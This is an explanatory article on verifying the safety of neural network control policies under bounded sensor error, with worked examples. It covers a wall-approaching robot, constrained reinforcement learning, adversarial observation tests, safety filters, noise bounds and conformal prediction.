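# Verifying the safety of trained control policies under bounded observation noise

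## What is a learned control policy, and what does it mean to verify one?

A control policy is a rule that turns measurements of a machine and its surroundings into commands for that machine. Adaptive cruise control in a car, for example, takes in speeds and a distance and outputs an acceleration. Engineers traditionally write such rules as equations, whereas a learned control policy is a neural network that does the same job. Training determines the network's behaviour by adjusting many internal numbers, either by copying an existing controller or by trial and error (reinforcement learning). *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve test problems for verification software, some of which involve networks that keep a car at a safe distance, issue climb and descent advisories to a pilot, stabilise a quadrotor or manoeuvre one spacecraft towards another.

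A network that performs well in training can still fail on an input slightly different from the training data, and real sensors always have some error. Training under explicit safety constraints lowers this risk but does not eliminate it. Formal verification checks whether any sensor error up to a stated size could lead the finished network to an unsafe action or a collision. Xiang and Johnson (2018) wrote in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* that neural controllers were still limited to systems with the lowest levels of safety integrity, because engineers lacked effective methods to predict all their outputs.

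### The control loop

A policy acts again and again, and each action changes the situation in which it acts next. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, describe one turn of the loop. The machine has a true state, for instance its position and speed. Sensors turn the state into an observation and add some error. The network takes the observation as its input and outputs an action, such as a motor command. The action moves the machine, perhaps together with a disturbance like a gust of wind, and the result is the next true state. In a simple form, with π for the policy and g for the physics:

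- observation: y = x + e
- action: u = π(y)
- next state: x′ = g(x, u)

The error e appears only in the first line, but it affects the action through y, and the action affects the next state. The physics starts from the true x, not from y. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) bases its model of noisy reinforcement learning on this difference between what the policy observes and the true state. Its example is a car that uses GPS coordinates to plan a route that would be clear from the reported position but runs into a wall from the car's actual position.

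Everett and colleagues assume only that the sensor error stays between a known lower and upper limit. Error limited in this way is called bounded observation noise, and the limit is usually written ε.

A network needs time to compute, so in the model that Xiang and Johnson use, the controller samples the sensors at fixed instants and holds its command until the next sample. In the problems that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the interval ranges from 0.02 seconds to one second, and a wrong command stays in force for all of it. The next observation then comes from a state that the wrong command helped to produce. Feedback often corrects the resulting error. For example, a car that braked a little late measures a shorter gap next time and brakes harder. Feedback cannot help if the late braking left no room, and it may not help if the observation errors keep pointing the same way.

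### A robot approaching a wall

A very small policy makes all of this concrete. A robot is x metres from a wall and drives towards it. It observes x + e, where |e| ≤ ε, and chooses its speed in metres per step by the formula

u = 0.5·ReLU(x + e − 0.5) − 0.5·ReLU(x + e − 2.5).

Its next distance is x − u, and a distance below 0.4 counts as a collision.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network as a sequence of layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a simple function to the results. One such function is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative ones with zero, so ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−3) = 0. A single ReLU puts one bend in an otherwise straight line, and networks with hundreds of them can represent very complicated functions.

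The robot's policy has two neurons and therefore two bends, at observed distances of 0.5 and 2.5 metres. At 0.5 or less, both neurons output zero and the robot stands still. Between 0.5 and 2.5, only the first neuron is active, and the speed is half of the observed distance minus 0.5. Past 2.5, the second neuron cancels any further increase and the speed stays at 1. The formula never gives a negative speed, so the robot cannot back away from the wall if it gets too close.

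Without noise (e = 0), a robot that starts at 2.0 metres moves like this:

| Step | Distance (m) | Speed (m per step) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.000 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 1.250 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.188 |
| 3 | 0.688 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 0.594 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.547 | 0.023 |

Each step halves the difference between the robot's distance and 0.5 metres, so after t steps the distance is 0.5 + 1.5/2ᵗ metres. The robot slows down and settles at 0.5 metres, 10 centimetres clear of the collision line.

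### Testing and proof

The table records one test, a single run from one starting distance that ended without a collision. Testers of real systems run many such tests in simulation and choose the cases deliberately. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three tasks for such methods: finding a disturbance that makes the system fail (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. All of them can reveal real faults, but a search that finds none proves little. Liu and colleagues point out that the possible inputs are effectively infinite, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail between the sampled points.

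A proof covers the distances between the rows of the table, which no number of extra rows could do. For the noise-free robot it takes three lines of algebra. From any distance above 2.5, the robot moves 1 metre and stops beyond 1.5. From any distance between 0.5 and 2.5, it covers half the gap to 0.5, so it cannot pass 0.5. From 0.4 to 0.5, it does not move. The robot therefore never collides if it starts at a distance of 0.4 or more.

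This proof went case by case, according to which neurons were active. Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, and a network with a few hundred of them has more combinations than any computer could list. Cleverer methods avoid listing most of them, though not in the worst case. Verifying neural networks is NP-complete, as Sasaki and colleagues note, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in running time on every instance.

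Testing therefore still has a role. Corso and colleagues present simulation as the option for systems that may be too complex to verify formally, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches both sampling-based failure analysis and formal reachability methods. Some verification tools, such as CORA from the Technical University of Munich, combine the two. CORA first simulates random runs to look for a quick failure. If it finds one, it checks that run again with rigorous bounds, because an ordinary simulation doesn't prove what the system does.

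### The verification question

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, state the problem with three ingredients. X is a set of inputs, typically all the observations that sensor error could produce around one state. The network is a function f. Y is the set of unsafe outputs. The question is then:

is there an x in X with f(x) in Y?

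In this formula x is the network's input, which is an observation, not the true state. One of the survey's examples is a robot that has an obstacle straight ahead and can move forward, left or right. The network scores each action and the robot takes the one with the highest score. X is a small box of sensor readings around the nominal one, and the unsafe outputs are those in which "forward" scores highest. For the robot at the wall, at a true distance of x metres, X is the interval from x − ε to x + ε, f is the two-neuron formula, and Y contains every speed greater than x − 0.4, because those speeds would take the robot over the collision line in a single step.

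The meaning of Y varies between papers. Liu and colleagues use it for the outputs that the property allows, so the property holds when every input in X gives an output in Y. Definitions also vary within the survey by Marzari and colleagues. For methods that compute a whole set of outputs, it defines a violation as that entire set lying in the unsafe region. Under that definition, taken literally, a policy that chose an unsafe speed for half of all possible sensor errors would not violate the property. The "is there an x" question is safer to use, because a single bad input is enough to make the answer yes.

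A verifier can return one of three answers. "Safe" means it has proved that no observation within the noise bound makes the network output an unsafe action. "Unsafe" means it has found such an observation, called a counterexample. "Undecided" means it ran out of time or its calculation was too coarse to tell.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the yearly competition for verification tools scores these answers. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided case earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance. When two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must provide a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it once to see whether the output is unsafe. A claim of safety cannot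 be checked as easily, because it concerns every input in X.

The most important property of a verifier is soundness, which means that it never reports an unsafe case as safe. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, since a program that always returned "undecided" would be sound. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always correctly determines whether a case is safe. All the methods that Liu and colleagues survey are sound, but only some are complete.

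Many of these verifiers give up completeness for speed, which they gain through over-approximation. Instead of the exact set of outputs the network can produce from X, the verifier computes a larger set that is easier to describe and certain to contain the exact one. Suppose that a network's true outputs range from 0.6 to 0.8 and that anything above 0.9 is unsafe. If the verifier computes a range of 0.5 to 0.85, that proves safety, even though some values in the range can never occur. If it computes a range of 0.5 to 1.0, the values above 0.9 might be real or might come only from the over-approximation, so a careful verifier returns "undecided" or tries again with more precision. PyRAT, one of the tools in the competition, always computes over-approximations but is also complete on ReLU networks. It splits a hard problem into smaller ones, on which the bounds are tighter.

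### One decision or a whole run

The question so far concerns a single decision. Marzari and colleagues separate verification methods that check one decision from those that check a whole run. A step-wise, or one-step, check tests whether the policy could choose an unsafe action at a given state, regardless of what happens afterwards. A multi-step, or closed-loop, check tests whether any run of the policy and the moving machine together could ever reach an unsafe state. In the wall example, the one-step check considers one distance and one sensor error. The closed-loop check considers a starting distance and a new error at every step, and it must show that no possible sequence of errors would bring the robot closer than 0.4 metres to the wall.

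A policy that passes the check at one state may still fail later in the run, because the robot moves to other states. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy may be robust at every time step and still violate safety as small errors compound. However, if "unsafe" refers to the state an action leads to, and the check succeeds at every safe state, then no run that starts in the safe region can leave it. The noise-free proof above worked this way. This requires far more than checking a handful of states, and the guarantee fails if even one safe state allows a step into an unsafe one.

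One-step checks need no model of the machine, and existing software for neural networks handles them directly. Marzari and colleagues call them the most mature class of tools in the field. A closed-loop check needs the equations of motion, or at least safe bounds on them. Everett and colleagues consider the exact set of reachable states computationally intractable, so they over-approximate it at each step and start the next step from the result. Xiang and Johnson argue that this is enough to show safety, because if the enlarged set stays out of the unsafe region, the true states inside it do too. But the looseness accumulates. An over-approximation at step ten includes the slack from the nine steps before it, and the set can grow until it touches the unsafe region even though no real run would.

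Marzari and colleagues regard the lack of standard benchmarks for closed-loop checks as an open problem. Sasaki and colleagues report on a competition, now in its eighth round, that has twelve shared benchmarks, but they name reinforcement learning as the training method for only two. The networks in these benchmarks receive the state itself as input, and the main uncertainty is where the system starts, so an error in every observation would be an additional source of uncertainty.

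Even so, all three answers occur. Of the 23 cases that CORA attempted in 2026, it proved 14 (one of them only for a smaller range of starting states), refuted 7 and left 2 undecided. One undecided case was a double pendulum. CORA's calculation was too imprecise to settle it, but two other tools found a proof after splitting the starting states into 225 and 72 pieces respectively. The other was the spacecraft, whose controller was trained by reinforcement learning and has to keep its speed under a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Its simulated runs look stable, but CORA's computed set of reachable states grows too large for a proof over the 40 seconds in question. A second tool, JuliaReach, found a proof only after halving the range of starting velocities. For the full range, the 2026 round produced neither a proof nor a counterexample.

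## Why does a policy trained under safety constraints still need checking?

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy only to collect as much reward as possible. A car rewarded for speed gains nothing by slowing down near a wall unless the designer subtracts reward for danger. Safe reinforcement learning records danger separately by giving each step a cost as well as a reward. The goal of training is then to find the policy with the highest reward among those that keep their cost within a set limit.

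Training under a safety budget makes policies safer, but the budget limits a statistic over many episodes, usually ones with accurate observations. Experiments since 2022 have repeatedly shown that a policy can stay well within its budget and still become very unsafe when its observations are slightly wrong.

### A budget for cost

The usual mathematical model is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget κ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, write the problem as

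maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ κ

Here V_r(π) and V_c(π) are the total reward and total cost that policy π collects on average, with later steps counting slightly less.

The cost is often a simple count. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds 1 to the cost for every step that a robot spends within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and treats anything under 0.4 metres as a collision. If the policy in the wall example starts more than 0.5 metres from the wall and its observations are accurate, it never comes closer than 0.5 metres. Its cost is therefore zero in every episode, which satisfies any budget.

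Lagrangian methods replace the budget with a price λ on cost. Training then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record the rewards and costs.
2. Adjust the network to increase reward minus λ times cost.
3. Compare the average cost C̄ with the budget and update the price: λ ← max(0, λ + β(C̄ − κ)), where β is a small step size.

Suppose the cost budget is 5, the step size β is 0.1 and the penalty weight λ starts at zero. A risky shortcut earns 10 extra reward and adds 4 to the cost, so it increases the penalized reward as long as λ is below 2.5. If the average cost stays at 15, λ rises by 1 each round. After three rounds λ is 3, and the shortcut reduces the penalized reward.

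The penalty weight λ rises only after the policy has exceeded the safety limit, so the policy can violate the constraint during training until λ settles, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). λ can also overshoot and make the policy too cautious, then fall and let it take too much risk. PID Lagrangian methods reduce this oscillation by setting λ from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated past excess, and its rate of change.

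Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to a small change in the policy, so that simple approximations of reward and cost stay accurate. Among the changes predicted to keep cost within the budget, it picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

### Constraining the worst episodes

All of these methods limit average cost, and an average can hide rare disasters. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) looks only at the bad end of the distribution. At level α, it is the average cost over the worst fraction 1 − α of episodes, so level 0.9 means the worst 10%. He and colleagues use the standard formula, in which C is the cost of an episode:

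CVaR_α(C) = min over u of { u + E[(C − u)⁺] / (1 − α) }

The term (C − u)⁺ is the amount by which C exceeds u, or zero if it doesn't. The best u is the value at risk, the cost at which the worst 10% begins. Training then keeps CVaR, rather than the mean cost, under the budget.

Suppose that 95 of 100 episodes have a cost of 0 and five have a cost of 20. The mean is 1. The worst ten episodes include all five with a cost of 20, so CVaR at level 0.9 is 10. The formula gives the same result, since u is 0 and the average excess of 1 divided by 0.1 is 10. The policy therefore meets a budget of 10 on either measure, even though one episode in twenty contains 20 steps in the danger zone. At level 0.95, the tail contains only the five bad episodes, so CVaR is 20 and the policy fails. The designer decides how much danger to accept by choosing α and the budget, and any budget above zero permits some.

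### What the budget leaves open

A single bad observation is enough to fail a formal check, so the check finds failures that an average would hide. It doesn't show whether those failures will occur daily or once a century. A cost that builds up over an episode, such as 20 steps near an obstacle, requires a closed-loop check because a one-step check can't measure it.

Training also has to estimate its statistic from a limited number of episodes. He and colleagues run 70 per training round, so the worst 10% is seven episodes. A fault that appears once in a thousand episodes will be absent from about 93% of such batches. A verifier has no sampling error within its input set because it covers every observation there. Sampling error returns if engineers check only a sample of states and assume the result holds for the rest.

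The critic, a second network that learns to predict the future cost of an action, adds another approximation. The policy is trained on these predictions, so it becomes too cautious to be useful if the critic overestimates risk and takes too much risk if the critic underestimates it. He and colleagues found their critic less reliable as a constraint signal because it learns partly from the data of earlier policies. They therefore set the penalty weight λ by comparing the budget with the value at risk plus the average cost of the latest episodes. This sum can be far from the CVaR. For the 100 episodes above, it is 0 + 1 = 1, while the CVaR is 10. With a CVaR budget of 5, λ would not rise even though the policy's CVaR was twice the budget.

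A verifier analyzes the policy network directly, so errors in the critic don't affect its result. But it needs a definition of "unsafe", which usually comes from the same people who wrote the cost function. If they forgot to include glass doors in the cost function, they will probably leave them out of the definition too.

A policy's safety also depends on which states it practised in during training. A policy that has learned to keep away from walls gets little practice near them, but a gust or late braking can still bring it close to one. A verifier can check such a state even if the policy never visited it in training, but someone has to choose the state. He et al. take their states from recorded runs of the policy, so their check provides little evidence about places those runs never reached.

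The remaining gap is observation noise, which He and colleagues say their training does not model and leaves to the check afterwards. In the wall example, suppose the sensor reads 0.2 metres too far at every step. The robot still heads for an observed distance of 0.5 metres, which is now a true distance of 0.3. From 2 metres, its distance after t steps is 0.3 + 1.7/2ᵗ, and on the fifth step it is 0.35 metres from the wall, past the collision line. Its training cost was zero both on average and in the tail, so no budget would have rejected it. A closed-loop check with ε = 0.2 would have rejected it, but one with ε = 0.05 would not, and the policy would still crash if the real error were 0.2.

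### Experiments with perturbed observations

In 2022 Liu, Guo and colleagues measured how much small observation errors affect policies trained under a cost limit. They used simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ant" robots in two tasks. In the Run task, a robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses one or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region and incurs a cost outside that region. They trained the policies with a PID Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5.

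Liu, Guo and colleagues then froze the networks and changed each number in the observation by at most ε, which was 0.05 for the cars and 0.025 for the other robots. In one test the changes were random. In others, they used the critics to search for the worst change at every step. One search was for the change that would lead the policy to the action with the highest predicted cost, and another was for the change that would lead it to the action with the highest predicted reward. They also trained new policies while perturbing the observations with the reward search, which is a form of adversarial training.

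The table gives the average cost per episode, over five training runs with 50 episodes each. "Directed noise" is the worse of the two search results. The last column compares the reward of the adversarially trained policy with that of the ordinary one when observations are accurate.

| Task | Accurate observations | Random noise | Directed noise | Directed noise, after adversarial training | Reward kept |
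|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 89% |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 6.6 | 65% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 85% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 2.2 | 61% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 6.8 | 51% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 5.7 | 66% |

With accurate observations, all six ordinary policies were under the limit of 5. Random noise pushed four of them over it, and directed noise pushed all six far over it.

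A search for higher reward can make a robot dangerous because the cost budget limits how much reward the robot can collect. Any policy that gets more reward than the best permitted one must be over budget. In Car-Run, the reward search raised the reward from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.2 to 184. An operator who watched only task performance would have thought the car was doing better than usual.

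Liu, Guo and colleagues also prove that where such tempting policies exist, the best permitted policy has an average cost exactly at the limit, so any increase violates the constraint. The proof uses a slightly enlarged class of policies. It doesn't fully explain the experiment, because the Car-Run policy's cost was only 0.2, against a limit of 5. My guess is that the car was driving just below the speed limit, which would keep its cost low but leave almost no margin in speed.

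A second result bounds the harm from one wrong observation. The expected future cost rises by at most

2Lε(p·C_m + γC_m/(1 − γ))

where L measures how sharply the choice of action changes with the observation, C_m is the largest cost of a step, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and γ is the discount factor. A smoother policy and more distance from danger both lower the bound. It is too loose to certify much, however. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, and with L = 1, C_m = 1 and ε = 0.05, it comes to about 20, which is four times the budget for a single wrong observation.

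More than one algorithm has this weakness. In Car-Circle, directed noise raised the cost from 0 to 49 for a method called FOCOPS and from 0.02 to 98 for another called CVPO. None of the tested methods constrained CVaR, so these results cannot show whether a tail constraint would have helped. He et al. verified policies trained with and without such a constraint and found that ranking them by average cost can give a different order from ranking them by verified safety.

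### Does directed noise matter?

The largest numbers in the table may overstate the risk from real sensors, which don't search for the worst possible error. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence both for and against this in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*. When they raised ε to 0.10 for four of the policies that Liu, Guo and colleagues had released, random noise alone increased the average cost from below 1 to between 12 and 129 in episodes of 300 steps.

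A physical robot, a small wheeled vehicle on an indoor track, was much less sensitive to random noise than to directed changes in its policy's inputs. The policy had trained under a budget that allowed it to exceed a speed limit in 5% of steps. Its inputs were the camera image, which software compressed into 128 numbers, and the measured speed and turning rate. With random changes of up to 0.1 in these inputs, the robot left the track in none of five runs. With directed changes of the same size, it left the track in 17 of 19 runs, failures that a test with random noise would have missed.

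How much the 17 failures matter depends on which errors can occur in service. Independent random errors in 130 numbers will almost never line up in the worst direction, but someone who had tampered with the perception software could make them line up. A miscalibrated sensor falls between these cases because its errors stay in the same direction. In the wall example, a constant offset is enough to cause a collision, but Fan and colleagues did not test one on the physical robot.

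### Training against noisy observations

Adding observation noise to training works quite well for the kind of noise the policy trains on. When Liu, Guo and colleagues trained with random noise, the cost under random noise fell to between 1 and 7, and it was within the limit in five of the six tasks. The same training did not help in Car-Run under directed noise, where the cost was still 184.

Adversarial training did far better there, as the table shows, bringing three of the six tasks within the limit under both searches and the other three close to it. It also reduced the reward by between 11% and 49%.

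Liu, Guo and colleagues prove that a policy which stays within its cost budget under the most costly perturbation stays within budget under every perturbation of that size, so training against that perturbation could in theory give a full guarantee. In practice, a search that relies on a learned critic has to find the perturbation, and their results show that it can miss. In Ant-Run, the search for maximum cost reached a cost of 66, while the search for maximum reward reached 121. In Drone-Circle, an older method that only tries to change the action as much as possible reached 42, while neither of the two newer searches got past 25. A search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case cost, because a worse perturbation may exist. Safety requires an upper limit, which a sound verifier gives.

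A policy that is robust to one kind of error may also not be robust to another. In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) took policies trained against the maximum-cost search and tested them under linked errors, which can change only by a limited amount from one step to the next. For a ball-shaped robot, the linked errors raised the cost from 9 to 25 in the Circle task and from 5 to 29 in the Run task, while for a car the cost hardly changed. Their own method, which trains against linked errors, had the lowest cost under them in all four tasks, but it did worse than the older method under the original maximum-cost search in all four.

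The size of the noise matters too. Fan and colleagues tested adversarially trained policies at ε = 0.10, nominally two to four times the noise in their training. These policies still had costs of 65 to 67 in the car's Circle task, against 97 for the ordinary policy, and they did worse than the ordinary policy in the drone's Run task. Policies with a penalty for changing their action when the observation changes held up better, and the best of them had costs of 0.8 and 0 in those two tasks. Liu, Guo and colleagues had found the opposite order in the car's Circle task at ε = 0.05, where the same kind of penalty left a cost of about 90. Fan and colleagues tested only one trained network per method and task, so the reversal may partly be chance. The penalty also cut reward by about half in the drone's Run task.

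Slower driving also helped. In the car's Run task, slower FOCOPS policies had no cost up to ε = 0.10. At 0.20, their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy.

Another candidate is to encourage randomness in the choice of actions. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) found in *Viability of Future Actions* that this leads a policy to keep more safe options open, which protects it when its actions are noisy. Noisy observations are a different problem, and in the 2022 experiments, the setting with the most randomness had a cost of 113 under the maximum-cost search in Car-Circle, compared with 66 when randomness was encouraged a hundred times less strongly.

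The case for relying on training is strongest when engineers know how the noise behaves. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) includes a small grid world with noisy and ambiguous observations. A planner that knew the noise model found a policy with an expected cost of 0.684, within the budget of 0.692. Its reward was 3.43, 18% below the 4.16 earned by a planner that could see the true state. If the application only requires a limit on average cost and the noise model is right, a worst-case check adds little. But a policy can meet that limit and still collide occasionally, so average cost is the wrong measure when a single collision is unacceptable.

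### Safety by construction

A check is also unnecessary when no output from the network can cause harm. The robot at the wall never moves more than 1 metre in a step, so if it is 1.4 metres or more from the wall, it cannot collide in the next step, even if its sensor is broken. Speed limiters and mechanical stops work the same way.

A filter between the network and the motors can extend this protection to every distance. Suppose it limits the speed to the observed distance minus 0.4 minus ε, or to zero if that is negative. The observed distance exceeds the true distance by at most ε, so the permitted speed is never more than the true distance minus 0.4. A robot that starts at 0.4 metres or more therefore never collides under any sequence of errors within the bound, and proving this doesn't require analysing the network.

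Shields and barrier functions apply this idea to harder problems, and *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) extends the requirement to every policy the agent uses during training. Such filters need information about the hazard, though, and *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) notes that they have no basis for acting when the observation does not include the obstacle. Marzari and colleagues add that when the filter contains a trained network, that network must be verified instead. The filter at the wall needs only two lines of algebra because distance is the whole state and the robot moves exactly as far as commanded.

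## What does "bounded observation noise" assume, and where does the bound come from?

The speed filter at the wall works only while the distance reading is at most ε too long. Every safety proof for a controller with noisy observations similarly assumes that each error stays within a bound. Engineers have to check separately whether real sensors meet this assumption, which depends on the hardware, the weather and the software that interprets the readings.

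### Any error, at any step

With y_t for the observation at step t and x_t for the true value, the assumption is

|y_t − x_t| ≤ ε at every step t

and nothing more. The error may stay the same for the whole run, switch sign at every step, or take whatever value does the most harm at that moment. This is a set-based model: it fixes which errors are possible and gives them no probabilities.

In the earlier example, the robot collided with the wall under a constant error of 0.2 metres. From the same start at 2 metres, a constant error of 0.15 metres also causes a collision, on the sixth step. If the errors are instead independent and uniformly distributed between −0.15 and 0.15 metres, they average to zero, but the robot still collides after about 20 steps on average. This happens because it can't back away: a reading that is too long takes it closer to the wall, while one that is too short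 only makes it slow down or stop. A robot that could reverse would recover some of that distance. These differences don't matter for a set-based check, since a collision is possible in every case.

A set-based model is more conservative than a random one about patterns of error inside the bound, but less conservative about errors outside it, which it treats as impossible. A normal distribution, the usual model of random error, has no largest value, and about one reading in 370 falls more than three standard deviations from the truth. A bound at three standard deviations excludes all of those readings.

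### One number or one interval per sensor

He and colleagues used a single ε of 0.01 for all the inputs of their navigation policy. Those inputs were 20 distances from a laser scanner (LiDAR), the distance and angle to the goal, and the robot's two previous commands. For input number i, the perturbed value is

s̃ᵢ = sᵢ + ε·zᵢ, with zᵢ anywhere between −1 and 1.

The physical meaning of 0.01 depends on the units, and He and colleagues do not say whether they rescaled the inputs. Many networks receive inputs rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. The table shows the difference rescaling makes for three inputs with plausible ranges, chosen here for illustration.

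| Input | Range | ε = 0.01 in raw units | ε = 0.01 after scaling to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 10 m | 1 cm | 10 cm |
| Angle | −180° to 180° (in radians) | 0.6° | 3.6° |
| Speed | 0 to 0.5 m/s | 1 cm/s | 0.5 cm/s |

After scaling, the same ε allows ten times as much error in distance but only half as much in speed. A result such as "safe at ε = 0.01" can't be compared with a sensor's error or another study's result until someone converts ε back to the original units.

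He and colleagues matched the value 0.01 to a noise setting in TD3, their training algorithm, so it didn't come from a sensor either. TD3 adds that noise to actions when it computes its learning targets. They also applied the 0.01 value to the previous commands, which a robot normally knows exactly because it issued them.

Giving each sensor its own interval, |eᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, avoids the problem of units because ε₁ can be in metres and ε₂ in degrees. The possible errors then form a box, and at its corners every sensor is wrong by its maximum at the same time. With 25 inputs and equal intervals, a corner is five times (√25) as far from the true observation as the largest error in a single input. A limit on the length of the whole error vector would exclude the corners. *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) uses one radius of this kind for the entire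 state estimate. That radius mixes metres with radians unless the engineers first choose a scale for each.

### Bounds that change with time or place

When a robot estimates its position by adding up its own movements, the estimate gets worse until something corrects it. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, verify a simulated rover whose bound on position error grows by 10 centimetres for every second since it last used its headlights.

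Error can also grow between two measurements. Jahanshahi and Chen assume that its rate of growth is at most L times the current error plus a constant w. If the error was at most r at the last measurement, then τ seconds later it is at most

r·e^(Lτ) + (w/L)(e^(Lτ) − 1).

With r = 0.10 metres, L = 1 per second and w = 0.2 metres per second, the bound is 0.13 metres after a tenth of a second and 0.29 metres after half a second. The next measurement brings it back to r, so measuring more often gives a tighter bound but requires more computation.

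Errors often depend on where the machine is and what it is doing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples: camera images blur at high speed, and laser beams reflect away from the scanner when they hit a surface at certain angles. In the paper's tests with a simulated model racing car, most of the error occurred near the corner of the track.

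Suppose the robot at the wall has a sensor with an error of up to 1 centimetre plus 2% of the distance, which is 5 centimetres at 2 metres but only 2 centimetres at half a metre. A constant bound valid at every distance up to 2 metres would have to be 5 centimetres everywhere, including next to the wall, where the error matters most. The state-dependent bound is tighter but harder to use, because a verifier works with a whole set of possible positions. If the bound varies across that set, the verifier must either apply the largest value or split the set and follow each part separately.

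### Data sheets, physics and measurements

The accuracy figure on a sensor's data sheet, the obvious source for ε, may not be a true bound. It may be a typical error or a standard deviation, which individual readings often exceed, and the manufacturer may have measured it under favourable conditions. The data sheet also leaves out any error introduced after the sensor. When a neural network estimates position from a camera image, most of the error may come from the network.

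Some bounds can be calculated from physics. If a robot approaches a wall at 1 metre per second and its distance reading is a tenth of a second old, the reading is 10 centimetres too long. This error is always in the dangerous direction, so averaging several readings doesn't remove it. For cameras and laser scanners, Geng, Waite and colleagues regard geometric models as tractable but incomplete, because they leave out effects such as reflected beams.

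Some studies choose the bound by hand. Geng, Waite and colleagues object that a manually chosen bound makes formal safety guarantees impossible. I think this goes too far. A proof for a hand-picked ε is still a correct statement about every error up to ε, although it gives no reason to believe that real errors stay within ε. Such a proof becomes useful when engineers find the largest ε that the policy tolerates and then measure whether their sensors' errors stay within it.

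### The taxiing aircraft

Lin and colleagues did almost exactly this for a simulated aircraft on a runway. A camera on the wing photographs the ground, and a network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error. A simple formula converts these estimates into a steering command. The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and fails if it gets 10 metres or more from the centreline.

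Lin and colleagues measured the errors by running the network on test images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, and comparing its estimates with the true values. For each level of coverage, meaning the share of observed errors that lie within the bounds, they then computed one bound for distance and one for heading. Bounds with a coverage of 0.99 leave out the largest 1% of errors. For each pair of bounds, they checked whether any sequence of errors within them could take an aircraft that started on the centreline off the runway within 20 seconds.

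Lin and colleagues proved the controller safe up to a coverage of 0.9968. At 0.997, the same controller was unsafe, though other settings of the steering formula still passed. The result applies to one starting state. The errors also come from simulated images, so a real camera on a wet runway could have a different error distribution.

A coverage of 0.9968 sounds like near-certainty, but it applies to single images, and a run contains many. Suppose that the camera takes ten images per second, which makes 200 in 20 seconds, and that each has an independent 0.9968 chance of producing an error within the bounds. The chance that all 200 do is

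0.9968²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

so nearly half of all runs would contain at least one error outside the bounds. Keeping 95% of runs entirely inside would take a coverage of about 0.99974 per image, well beyond the level at which this controller becomes unsafe.

Both the independence and the number 200 are assumptions. Lin and colleagues model time as continuous and do not specify a camera rate. With one image per second, 94% of runs would stay inside the bounds, and with 30 per second only 15% would. Independence is also doubtful, because neighbouring images show nearly the same piece of runway, so a skid mark that causes a large error in one image will probably cause one in the next few. With 200 images, a run has an average of 0.64 errors outside the bounds whether or not errors are independent, but if they came in bursts of ten, about 94% of runs would have none. If 0.9968 holds for distance and heading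 separately, the share of images with both errors inside the bounds could be as low as 0.9936, which would lower the 0.53 to 0.28.

The proof doesn't cover a run with an error outside the bounds, but the aircraft won't necessarily crash. One bad image in 200 turns the steering the wrong way for a tenth of a second, and the following images correct it. Errors make the controller fail at 0.997 only if they keep pushing the aircraft towards the edge. So 0.53 is how often the proof applies, and the share of runs that end safely could be far higher.

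### Conformal prediction

The multiplication disappears if engineers calibrate the bound on whole runs instead of single observations. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this without assuming any shape for the error distribution. In the version that Jahanshahi and Chen use, it works as follows:

1. Record N runs for which the true states are known.
2. Take the largest error in each run as that run's score.
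3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a permitted failure rate α, use the score in position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the bound.

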